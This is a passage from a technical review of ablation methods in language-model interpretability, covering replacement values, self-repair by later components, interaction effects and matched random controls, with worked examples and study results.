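The optimal constant depends on the loss. Under squared error, the mean is the best constant, with a loss of 16, compared with 20 for the constant 10, 32 for resampling and 160 for zero. Li and Janson show that the mean is always the best constant for squared error if the rest of the model is linear in the component's output. Language models are far from linear, so the mean may be a poor choice for them.

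The squared losses also show that resampling is a harsher test than the mean, because it produces twice the squared change in the output on average, which means moving the output about √2 times as far. Kousar and Zia point out the same ratio. In their smallest model, resampling did significantly more harm than the mean in seven of 12 blocks and significantly less in none.

When the optimal constant replaces the component, all the loss falls on the rarer inputs. Ten randomly chosen test items have an 11% chance of including none of these inputs, and the component would then appear to do nothing.

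### Optimal ablation

The optimal constant a* never gives a higher expected loss than another total ablation on the same population of inputs. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the component's output is fixed at a. By definition, a* minimizes g. Any other total ablation uses values that are independent of the input x, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over those values, and an average cannot be below the minimum. In the example, g(10) = 2 and g(20) = 8, and resampling uses 10 four times as often as 20, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. The proof does not cover counterfactual patches, because their value depends on x.

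Li and Janson argue that this minimum is the right measure of importance. If one total ablation raises the loss more than another, missing information can't explain the difference, because both remove all of the component's information. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, using the task about Mary and John. Their loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predicted probabilities are from the intact model's.

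| | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per component | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, 89% of the damage from zeroing was avoidable. The theorem implies that the optimal constant does the least damage of the total ablations, so the last row is better evidence for the method. Li and Janson regard counterfactual patching as the best of the earlier measures where researchers can construct good pairs, and the optimal constant's ranking of components is the closest to the ranking from counterfactual patching. These results come from only one task in one small model.

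Li and Janson also tested optimal constants on factual recall in the larger GPT-2-XL. The standard method adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activity in a few layers at a time to see which bring the answer back. With noise, restoring five attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2% of the probability of the right answer. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, the best five layers recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The optimal constant therefore showed more clearly where the fact becomes available.

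Li and Janson acknowledge two weaknesses. Some components may have no neutral value, because every possible output conveys something definite about the input. A constant chosen to rescue performance may also activate a pathway that the intact model doesn't rely on for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, since redundant pathways would waste capacity. However, Makelov and colleagues found a patch that worked through a normally inactive direction, which is a reason for caution.

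Later comparisons differ on how much the choice matters. When Li and Subramani repeated their circuit experiments with means instead of zeros, their main conclusions held, and the accuracy drops from zeros and means correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and blocks. But zeroing had made circuits of neurons look less specific to their tasks. With means, the specificity gap for those circuits rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points under one method of estimating importance and from 26.8 to 30.7 under the other.

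The choice of replacement mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which tested whether ablating GPT-2 small's heads one at a time identifies heads known to act as backups for others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the resulting ranking of heads scored 0.603 when each ablated head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* bases its main results on counterfactual patches. In a check on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, these patches lowered accuracy more than mean or zero replacements did. The paper explains that the patches push the model towards the wrong answer, so the size of the drop shouldn't be read as the effect of losing the neurons alone.

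Comparing replacements is a weak robustness check when the replacements are nearly identical. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of damaging a model's weights, rather than its outputs, by setting them to zero or to the average of the whole weight matrix. The results were almost the same, but that average is very close to zero. Using the averages of single rows or columns made the generated text more variable. The comparison used 20 prompts.

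### How much signal each replacement removes

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. Let such a neuron have the value a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

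λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, as a counterfactual patch does, and a dose of 0 puts it midway between the two, where it favours neither verdict. Below −1, the neuron signals the opposite verdict more strongly than it does for the partner statement.

Zero ablation has a dose of 2m/Δ and mean ablation a dose of 2(m − ā)/Δ, where ā is the mean over the reference set. Both depend on the pair. Take three invented pairs whose six values average 4:

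| Value on true statement | Value on false statement | m | Δ | Dose on the true statement from zero | Dose on the true statement from the mean (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.5 | −1 | −11 | −3 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −2 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

Substituting the mean removes exactly the signal in the first pair and overshoots in the second. In the third, it strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove, because 4 is further towards "true" than the neuron's normal value of 3.5.

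Zeroing also affects true and false statements differently. In the first pair, its dose on the false statement is +2, which makes that statement look even more false, but it makes the true statement look false too. Zeroing would then show heavy damage on a test set of true statements and possibly none on a test set of false ones.

In their real data, Ahmad and colleagues found doses from mean ablation as large as 5.1 in either direction. With resampling from a balanced set of statements, the donor statement is about equally likely to have the same verdict, which leaves the signal roughly intact, or the opposite verdict, which roughly reverses it. Drawing one donor per prompt therefore adds a good deal of noise, which more draws would reduce.

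For doses between −1 and +1, the contributions of most of the later components tested changed roughly in proportion to the dose. Beyond −1, the response levels off. So when doses vary widely across prompts, the average damage differs from the damage at the average dose. The study also uses the proportional response to explain why models seem to compensate for ablations.

A large dose does not always mean a large disturbance. In both of the first two invented pairs, replacing the neuron's value with the mean changes it from 6 to 4 on the true statement, but the dose is 0 in one pair and −3 in the other because their contrasts differ. The scale also requires matched pairs, and Ahmad and colleagues tested it mainly on true-or-false verdicts read from a single word. With more than two possible answers, the same replacement can be a different dose for each later component that takes it as input.

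### The reference set is a sample too

Means and optimal constants are calculated from a finite set of reference inputs, so a small or unusual set changes the intervention, and adding more test items cannot correct this.

The mix of reference inputs matters as well as their number. If a fraction q of the reference statements have the same verdict as the test statement, the average dose from the mean is 2q − 1. When 80% of the reference statements are true, the average dose is +0.6 for true test statements and −0.6 for false ones, so the same ablation weakens the signal for true statements and reverses it for false ones. Ten statements drawn at random from a balanced population would typically shift the average dose away from zero by about 0.3 by chance.

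Optimal constants can go wrong more abruptly. In the worked example, the best constant for a sample is its median. With five calibration inputs, there is a 6% chance that most of them give 20, which would make the fitted constant 20 and the true loss 8 instead of 2. With 25 inputs, the chance is below 0.1%. A language model needs a vector of constants for each component, often a separate one for each position, so there are many more ways to fit quirks of the calibration set. The loss must therefore be measured on inputs that weren't used for fitting. In their factual-recall experiment, Li and Janson fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and tested on the other 40%.

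Even a large reference set can have very few samples for some positions in the prompt. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples, separately for each position, but their prompts varied in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would come from that prompt alone and so would identify it. They avoided this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

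A small reference set is sometimes enough for computing means. Kousar and Zia used 256 images that were also in the test set. When they rescored every effect on 48,000 images outside all their reference sets, none changed by more than 0.024 points.

### Which replacement fits which claim

| Claim | Replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer can delete the component outright | Zero or layer skip | None for this claim, but the damage may reflect only a missing constant |
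| The model uses the way the output varies across these inputs | Mean | Hides anything the component does on every input in the reference set |
| The model needs information from the component | Optimal constant | May bring an unused pathway into play |
| Two kinds of input are interchangeable for this component | Resampling from one kind to the other | Depends on which donors the experimenter happens to draw |
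| The component carries a particular detail | Counterfactual patch | Misleads the model as well as depriving it of information |

A result from one row only weakly supports a claim in another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for models in which several components add to a score that decides the answer. A patch changes the score in proportion to the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, while zeroing changes it in proportion to the value on the current input, so neither effect limits the size of the other. For example, if the component outputs 10 on one input and 11 on the other, patching changes its output by 1, while zeroing changes it by at least 10.

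Nepal and colleagues skipped layer 23, so their result supports the claim that the model cannot do maths with that layer deleted. To test whether the model needs what the layer computes from each problem, they could replace the layer's contribution with its average over general text, and then with its average over maths problems. If the general average restored the scores, later layers had mostly been missing a constant. If only the maths average restored them, the layer may supply something that all maths problems share, such as a signal that the text is mathematical.

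Researchers disagree about which replacement should be the default. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal to treat zero ablation as the gold standard, while Li and Subramani call zero arbitrary and see no reason to expect it to be neutral. Reviews of patching methods recommend counterfactual inputs. Li and Janson object that choosing counterfactual pairs is subjective, and that for many behaviours nobody knows how to construct them.

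It is also unclear whether any replacement can keep a model within its normal range. Li and Janson point out that the values of the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so changing one almost always creates a combination that never occurs naturally, even if the new value is common by itself. Training a model with random components switched off would make zero a neutral value, but it would also encourage the model to distribute its computation across many components, which makes their functions harder to identify.

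Part of the dispute is over what "important" means. For Li and Janson, a component is unimportant to a task if replacing its output with some constant doesn't hurt performance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a method for splitting a network's weights into parts, uses a stricter test, under which a part is unimportant on an input only if the network's output stays the same no matter how much of the part the experimenter removes. If a component outputs the same constant on every input and the network needs that constant, the component is unimportant by Li and Janson's definition but would be important under the stricter test.

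## Compensation by the components that remain

A component can contribute a lot to a model's output and still have a small ablation effect, because the remaining components may offset its loss. GPT-2 small has three attention heads, known as name movers, that help write the correct name at the end of prompts like the one about Mary and John. In the intact model, the correct name scores 2.57 logits higher than the wrong one. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.) *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three heads reduced this difference only to 2.29.

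The 11% drop understates the name movers' role because eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits once the name movers were gone. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Researchers call this self-repair. The name suggests a purpose, but nobody trained these models to survive the loss of a head.

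### Direct and total effects

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing two effects of the same ablation. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the intact model. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when later components recompute from their altered input.

The direct effect is easy to calculate in a transformer because each component adds its output to the residual stream. A final normalization divides the stream by a scale S, and the model then reads off the logits. Apart from a constant,

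logit of a token = Σ w·cᵢ / S

where cᵢ is what component i adds at the last position and w is the direction in the stream that raises this token's logit. Each term is one component's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

In their example, a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token, but ablating it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits.

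This is a net figure, so failures in some later components can cancel compensation by others, and a result near zero doesn't show that nothing compensated. The formula gives a large negative number for early layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that these layers contribute almost nothing directly, yet removing one does a lot of harm because later layers depend on its output.

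### From whole layers to single heads

McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured every layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer before and after.

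Removing attention layer 18, for instance, increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. A layer's direct effect and the compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

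Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so encourages redundancy. This model was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have another cause as well.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ran Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of its training data. Many heads showed self-repair on average, as did heads in other model families, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. When the same head was ablated, later components might restore none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. A handful of prompts could therefore make a head look essential, idle or harmful.

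Some of this repair needs no reaction from any other component. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller scale, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The total effect is 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce nearly all the self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's example. They roughly estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. The offset also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale shrank 91% of the time when the head's output was resampled and every time when it was set to zero.

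Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, though the neurons differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

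### Recruited backups or released opposition

Ahmad and colleagues think later units already counteract the signal in the intact model, and simply do so less when its source is ablated. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states of the model. A unit that switches on when a signal disappears can give the same two readings as one that always responds in proportion to the signal.

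They therefore varied the signal from the core neurons for a true-or-false verdict gradually, along their dose scale from +1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). At each dose λ, they measured a later unit's contribution E, the margin lost when the unit takes the value it would have on the partner statement. Between −1 and +1, their results fit a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is how strongly the core signal affects the unit's contribution. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

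Suppose a hypothetical counterweight has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the intact model it contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, against the verdict. When the signal is removed, it contributes +0.5. A researcher who saw only those two values might report that the unit had started compensating for the loss, although its response to the signal never changed.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to the response of each of the 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, using doses of +1, 0 and −1. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. When they tested the lines at doses of +½ and −½, the typical error was 9% of the unit's range of response. A line would have fitted badly for a unit that stayed flat until the signal fell below some threshold.

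The proportion of counterweights may not generalize, because the study considered only units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The evidence also comes mainly from one task, and the answer was read at a single position. The study also applied the method to GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John, where seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the line, all of them counterweights.

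*Conditional Co-Ablation* instead describes the same circuit as one in which ablation activates dormant backups. Its best evidence comes from a test that removed the name movers and held the eight documented backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. Holding the backups fixed lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits, so their response to the ablation accounts for part of the repair.

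That result is compatible with a straight line. A negative slope means only that a head's contribution grows as the signal weakens, not that the head opposes the right answer in the intact model. As a group, the backups already contribute 0.57 logits toward the right answer in the intact model, so "dormant" is too strong a word for the group. Rushing and Nanda add that on more varied text the supposed backups sometimes copy names with the name movers still in place, which makes "backup" a doubtful description of their function.

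Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the two kinds of compensation by adding up every component's direct contribution on the same kind of prompt. Some heads copy the right name, and others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of whatever name the model is about to produce. Their accounting is exact up to rounding:

loss of margin = contribution removed − suppression released − extra support from other components − normalization

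After the ten strongest copying heads in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, extra support from other components 0.51, and normalization the rest. Both weaker suppression and extra support therefore occurred in the same model on the same task.

The balance changes with the size of the model. The table gives three of the six Pythia models they tested on 2,000 new prompts, with the same freezing method (all values in logits):

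| Model | Contribution removed | Loss of margin | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing the heads slightly improved the margin, and most of the loss appeared only when the suppression heads were also frozen. In the largest model, the margin fell by over two thirds of the removed heads' contribution even without freezing. Two models can therefore show the same ablation effect even if the heads contributed very different amounts, so comparing ablation effects does not show which model relies more on the heads.

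These results don't settle whether the extra support starts only when something fails or varies gradually with the signal. Gupta and colleagues removed more and more heads but did not vary one signal smoothly, and the freezing tests show only that a response matters. Ahmad and colleagues' lines are the best evidence that the response was there all along, at least for verdicts. To find out whether language models also contain components that stay inactive until something fails, researchers would need to run the same graded test on other tasks, with units not chosen for what their weights promote.

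### Why single effects do not add up

Compensation is one reason why the effect of removing two components can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The difference is their interaction:

interaction = effect of removing A and B − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) deleted layers from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher is worse.

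| Layers removed | Rise in perplexity | Sum of the single rises |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% | |
| 13 | 6.5% | |
| 15 | 5.4% | |
| 5 and 15 | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 22.3% | 17.0% |

Part of the excess comes from measuring the effects in perplexity. If the three layers had independent effects on the loss, their effects on perplexity would multiply, and the expected rise would be 1.051 × 1.065 × 1.054 − 1, or 18.0%. The observed 22.3% is still clearly larger. Garcia's explanation is that each removal disturbs the input on which later layers depend, so the next removal does more harm. Layers that compensate for one another would produce the same pattern, and the perplexities alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

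The gap is wider in a small transformer that Xu (2026) describes in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. The model has 51 million parameters and learned from children's stories, some of which ended by asking for a codeword mentioned earlier. Xu zeroed four heads in the first layer and scored the model on 2,000 such questions:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
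| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |

The drops in accuracy from removing each head alone add up to 0.366, but removing all four together lowered accuracy by 0.692. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.847. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time on 100 questions would expect to lose about one correct answer by removing head 3, and would probably discard that head.

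Xu calls the heads redundant. They may be, but the same accuracy results can occur without compensation. Suppose the right codeword leads by 3 logits, each of four heads adds 1 logit to that lead, and no other component responds when heads are removed. Removing any one head leaves the answer right, but removing all four makes it wrong. A graded score such as the margin would help separate the two explanations.

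Enlarging the removed set can also undo damage. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looks for the smallest set of neurons and attention channels whose removal changes a model's prediction. Searching by repeated halving would be quicker, but it assumes that if removing a set changes the prediction, removing any larger set that contains it will too. In all four architectures where he checked this, a larger removal sometimes restored a prediction that a smaller one had changed. Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network is a simple example of how this can happen, since silencing a whole neuron there did less damage than cutting its loop.

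Researchers also cannot predict the effect of a removal by adding up direct contributions. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction in a model the size of GPT-2 small, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their direct contributions.

### Testing for compensation

A researcher who wants to say that a component is unimportant needs more than a small single effect. The following steps make the claim much safer:

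1. **Remove components singly, then in pairs, then in groups.** A model with 28 layers has 378 pairs, which is often manageable. GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples, so with heads the experimenter has to be selective.
2. **Remove a known set and retest everything else.** *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows once the known set has gone. With the three name movers as that set, the ranking scored 0.941 out of 1 at identifying the documented backups, up from 0.603 for ablating heads singly. The method needs a good starting set, and it works less well elsewhere. In twelve further tests, its average rank agreement with measured repair was only 0.123.
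3. **Hold later components at their intact values where possible.** Freezing all of them, along with the final scale, isolates the direct effect. Freezing a few suspects measures how much of the repair they carry.
4. **Score the margin between the right answer and its strongest rival.** Removing components shrinks the stream and can raise every logit at once. Oskin found that in some models the raw logit and the margin disagreed about the direction of an effect up to 45% of the time.

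Freezing has its own risk because it combines activity from a damaged run with activity from an intact one. In the 2.8B model, freezing the backups raised the loss to 1.32 logits, more than the 0.89 that the ablation removed. The backups may also have been offsetting indirect damage, or the mismatch itself may have done some harm. Freezing heads that hardly respond to the ablation is a useful check.

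Whichever effect a study measures, it should name it, because each answers a different question:

| Effect reported | Held at intact values | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Nothing | What does the model lose without the component? |
| Direct | All later components and the final scale | What did the component itself write to the output? |
| Total with suspects frozen | Only the suspected compensators | How much of the loss were they offsetting? |

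Nepal and colleagues measured total effects and skipped one layer at a time. Their finding that Qwen's maths scores collapse without layer 23 holds even if other layers compensated, because any compensation was too weak to prevent the collapse. But compensation does weaken the inference that layers with small effects contribute little to maths. It also weakens the comparison with trivia, because layer 23 might contribute to both tasks while the remaining layers can make up for its absence only on trivia. To check, they could skip layer 23 together with each of the other 27 layers in turn and see whether trivia scores fall by much more than the two layers' separate effects would suggest.

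## Comparing the damage with random removals of the same size

Compensation can hide what a component contributes, but researchers can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a component with damage that removing almost anything of its size would have caused. Suppose that 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matter for nearly every task. A random set of 30 heads has a 91% chance of including at least one of them, so removing 30 heads will usually lower any score, whatever the researcher thinks those heads do. Larger removals also make the input to later layers less like what they normally receive. To account for these effects, researchers can compare the damage with that from a matched random control, which ablates randomly chosen components equal in number to the ones under study and, if possible, similar in size and depth. Li and Subramani ablated random sets for this kind of comparison.

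### Building the control

When only one layer is removed, the controls don't need to be sampled at random because every other layer can be tested. Nepal and colleagues skipped each layer of Qwen2.5-7B in turn, so the other 27 layers serve as the control for layer 23.

To build a control for a set of heads, researchers usually count the target heads in each layer and draw the same number at random from that layer's other heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this for "receiver heads", whose attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences. These heads are more common in late layers, so a control drawn from the whole network would also have compared late layers with early ones. This matching isn't possible when more than half of a layer's heads are targets. If 60% were targets, *Thought Anchors* used the 60% with the lowest receiver-head scores as the control, so 20% of the layer's heads were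 in both sets.

Huang drew the replacement heads in each layer without picking any head twice, and excluded the targets. This prevents one head from standing in for several targets and keeps a target out of its own control. The same method works for other components, such as the memory channels of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

The researcher then needs to know where the targeted result falls among the random ones. If b of R random sets do at least as much damage as the targeted set, the rank p-value is

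p = (b + 1)/(R + 1)

Even if no random set does as much damage as the target set, the p-value can't fall below 0.17 with five draws, 0.048 with 20 or 0.004 with 250. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses the same idea to formally test whether a proposed circuit beats a chosen fraction of random circuits of the same size. To check whether the proposed circuit is necessary, the test can draw the random circuits from the rest of the model.

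Random draws must also be independent to count separately. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) shuffled all of a model's heads into five random orders and removed progressively more heads from the top of each. If one order starts with a critical head, every set taken from it contains that head. The study therefore has only five independent draws, however many set sizes it tests. The random sets have the same number of heads as the targeted sets, but they aren't matched for depth in the model.

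Huang compared the five heads that mattered most for copying words with 1,000 random sets of five heads, matched by layer. On new examples, the five heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats. The random sets averaged 0.051, and none reached 0.412. The draws took almost no compute because Huang had already ablated each head singly and only averaged those results in different combinations. This method ignores interactions between heads, so it does not show what removing five heads together would do.

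### How many draws are enough

The number of draws needed depends on how much the random sets differ. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They selected a set of 100 heads in each of 12 ways and ran two tests on every set.

One test stopped the heads from attending to the image, measured how much less likely the right answer became, and subtracted the corresponding drop for an unrelated image. The two best sets of heads scored 0.116 and 0.126, while 250 layer-matched random sets for each averaged almost exactly zero. The targeted scores were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random mean, so almost any single random set would have given the same impression.

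The other test forced the heads to look at one region of the image. Its score was the gain in the right answer's probability when that region showed the answer instead of a distractor. On this test, single random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. One selected set scored 0.148, and the 20 random sets compared with it averaged 0.147. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set, and that comparison could have made the same heads look powerful or useless depending on which set was drawn.

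Even after many random draws, the chosen heads might matter more than their neighbours for everything the model does. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also blocked sets that they expected to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. None scored above 0.025. This result supports the claim that the selected heads carry visual information, and it does so better than more random sets of 100 would have.

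### Two hybrid models

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) used random controls to find out how much two small language models depend on each of their two ways of moving information between positions. These are ordinary attention and a running memory like that of a recurrent or state-space layer.

Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 18 use a memory of this kind (called linear attention) and 6 use ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with a state-space path and an attention path side by side. The study also included Qwen2.5-0.5B, a plain transformer with 24 layers.

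The two designs required different interventions. In Qwen3.5, Borobia and colleagues skipped whole layers, which also removed the layers' feed-forward blocks. In Falcon, they zeroed one path and left the other path and the feed-forward blocks running.

They tested the models on five benchmarks and on Wikipedia text. The number of questions is in brackets. They used so few GSM8K questions that each score has a wide uncertainty interval.

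| Model | MMLU, general knowledge (2,000) | GSM8K, maths (100) | ARC-Challenge, science (299) | HellaSwag, common sense (2,000) | TruthfulQA, factuality (790) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, intact | 48.9% | 35% | 74.2% | 51.6% | 28.5% | 7.6 |
| Without linear attention | 25.0% | 0% | 26.1% | 26.8% | 23.0% | 268,337 |
| Without attention | 21.4% | 0% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 26.7% | 625 |
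| Falcon, intact | 56.8% | 40% | 73.6% | 51.2% | 22.3% | 5.6 |
| Without state-space paths | 22.4% | 3% | 21.1% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 295 |
| Without attention | 22.8% | 0% | 21.4% | 36.9% | 22.7% | 17.7 |

Removing either pathway left the models scoring close to chance on most of the benchmarks. The pathways appear to differ clearly in their effect on perplexity. In Qwen3.5, removing linear attention raised perplexity about 35,200-fold, while removing ordinary attention raised it 82-fold. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the linear-attention and state-space pathways contribute most to predicting the next token.

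For Qwen3.5, that comparison is between removing 18 layers, three quarters of the network, and removing six. Removing three times as many layers, along with their feed-forward blocks, would probably do more harm whatever their type. The Falcon comparison is fairer because both ablations remove one path from every block and keep the feed-forward part. In Falcon, perplexity rose 53-fold without the state-space paths and 3.2-fold without attention.

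To account for the different numbers of linear-attention and attention layers in Qwen3.5, Borobia and colleagues also removed 18 or six layers at random. Averaged over the five benchmarks and three draws, accuracy was 19.9% without 18 random layers, compared with 20.2% without the linear-attention layers. It was 20.6% without six random layers, compared with 21.0% without the attention layers. The results for Falcon were similarly close. They take this as a sign that accuracy depends strongly on how much computation an ablation disrupts and where, not only on the type of computation.

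A floor effect explains the match at least as well. A model that guessed on the four multiple-choice benchmarks and solved no maths problems would average roughly 20%. All the damaged models scored at that level, so their averages could hardly have differed. HellaSwag was the one benchmark on which both models stayed well above chance without attention, and averaging its score with the others hides this. A random control for HellaSwag alone would be more informative.

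### An average that rests on one draw

Perplexity has no such floor. Borobia and colleagues made five random draws for each number of layers:

| Layers removed from Qwen3.5 | Perplexity, targeted removal | Mean perplexity, random removal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 268,337 | 1,748,920 | 766,270 |
| 6 | 625 | 41,154 | 81,609 |

On average, removing six random layers is 66 times as harmful as removing the six attention layers. The standard deviation for the random removals is twice the mean, which suggests that a few extreme values dominate, since the quantity can't be negative. Borobia and colleagues report that one draw included layer 0 and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350.

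Those four are below 625, so the comparison reverses. If the random set excludes layer 0, removing six random layers typically does less damage than removing the attention layers, which makes the attention layers look more important than other layers.

Layer 0 also changes the vectors that pass through it by almost twice their length, whereas the other layers change them by 0.5 to 0.6 times their length on average. It is a linear-attention layer, so the targeted set of attention layers could not have included it. A control matched for depth would replace each attention layer in that set with a nearby linear-attention layer and leave out layer 0.

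Removing 18 random layers is not a good control for removing the 18 linear-attention layers. The model has only six other layers, so any random set of 18 must include at least 12 of the linear-attention ones.

The control sets, like the test items, are a sample. A random set of six layers out of 24 has a 25% chance of including layer 0. If Borobia and colleagues repeated their five draws many times, about 24% of the repeats would contain no set with layer 0, and in those the mean would probably be near 350. If two of the five sets contained layer 0, the mean would be around 82,000. Measuring perplexity on more text would not reduce this variation.

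The mean of 41,154 is calculated correctly and may even be close to the true average over all possible sets of six layers, but it doesn't represent any of the five draws. Plotting every draw would have made this obvious. The median would also have helped, since one extreme value barely changes it. Averaging the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, would have reduced the gap from 66-fold to at most twofold.

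The same problem affects the comparison with the plain transformer. Removing six random layers raised the transformer's perplexity about 640,000-fold on average and Qwen3.5's about 5,400-fold. Borobia and colleagues interpret this 119-fold difference as a sign that the hybrid tolerates damage better. However, the hybrid's average comes almost entirely from the draw that included layer 0, and the transformer's may also depend on a few draws. Both models have 24 layers, so removing the same positions from each and comparing medians would be a better test of typical tolerance.

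### A set of heads that clearly stands out

A few random draws can be enough when the targeted effect is very large. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used only the weights of GPT-2 small to calculate which heads are positioned to read what other heads write, and grouped the heads by these connections. One group of 30 contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time.

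To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Nothing but copying can help with the second half, so the measure of copying is

induction gain = average loss on the first half − average loss on the second half

The gain was 12.40 nats in the intact model. Replacing the 30 heads' outputs with their means destroyed 94.7% of it. Five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. A rank test with five draws gives a p-value of only 0.17, but a sixth draw would have to be very different from the others to change the conclusion.

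Other results from the same model show why such a small control is usually risky. Ablating the 24 heads in the group that are not induction heads and do not feed them destroyed 13.5% of the gain. The median for five random sets of 24 heads was 5.6%, but one set destroyed 36.1%. A researcher who had drawn only that set would have concluded that the 24 heads in the group matter less than average.

Wang repeated the experiment on other models, where matching sometimes failed:

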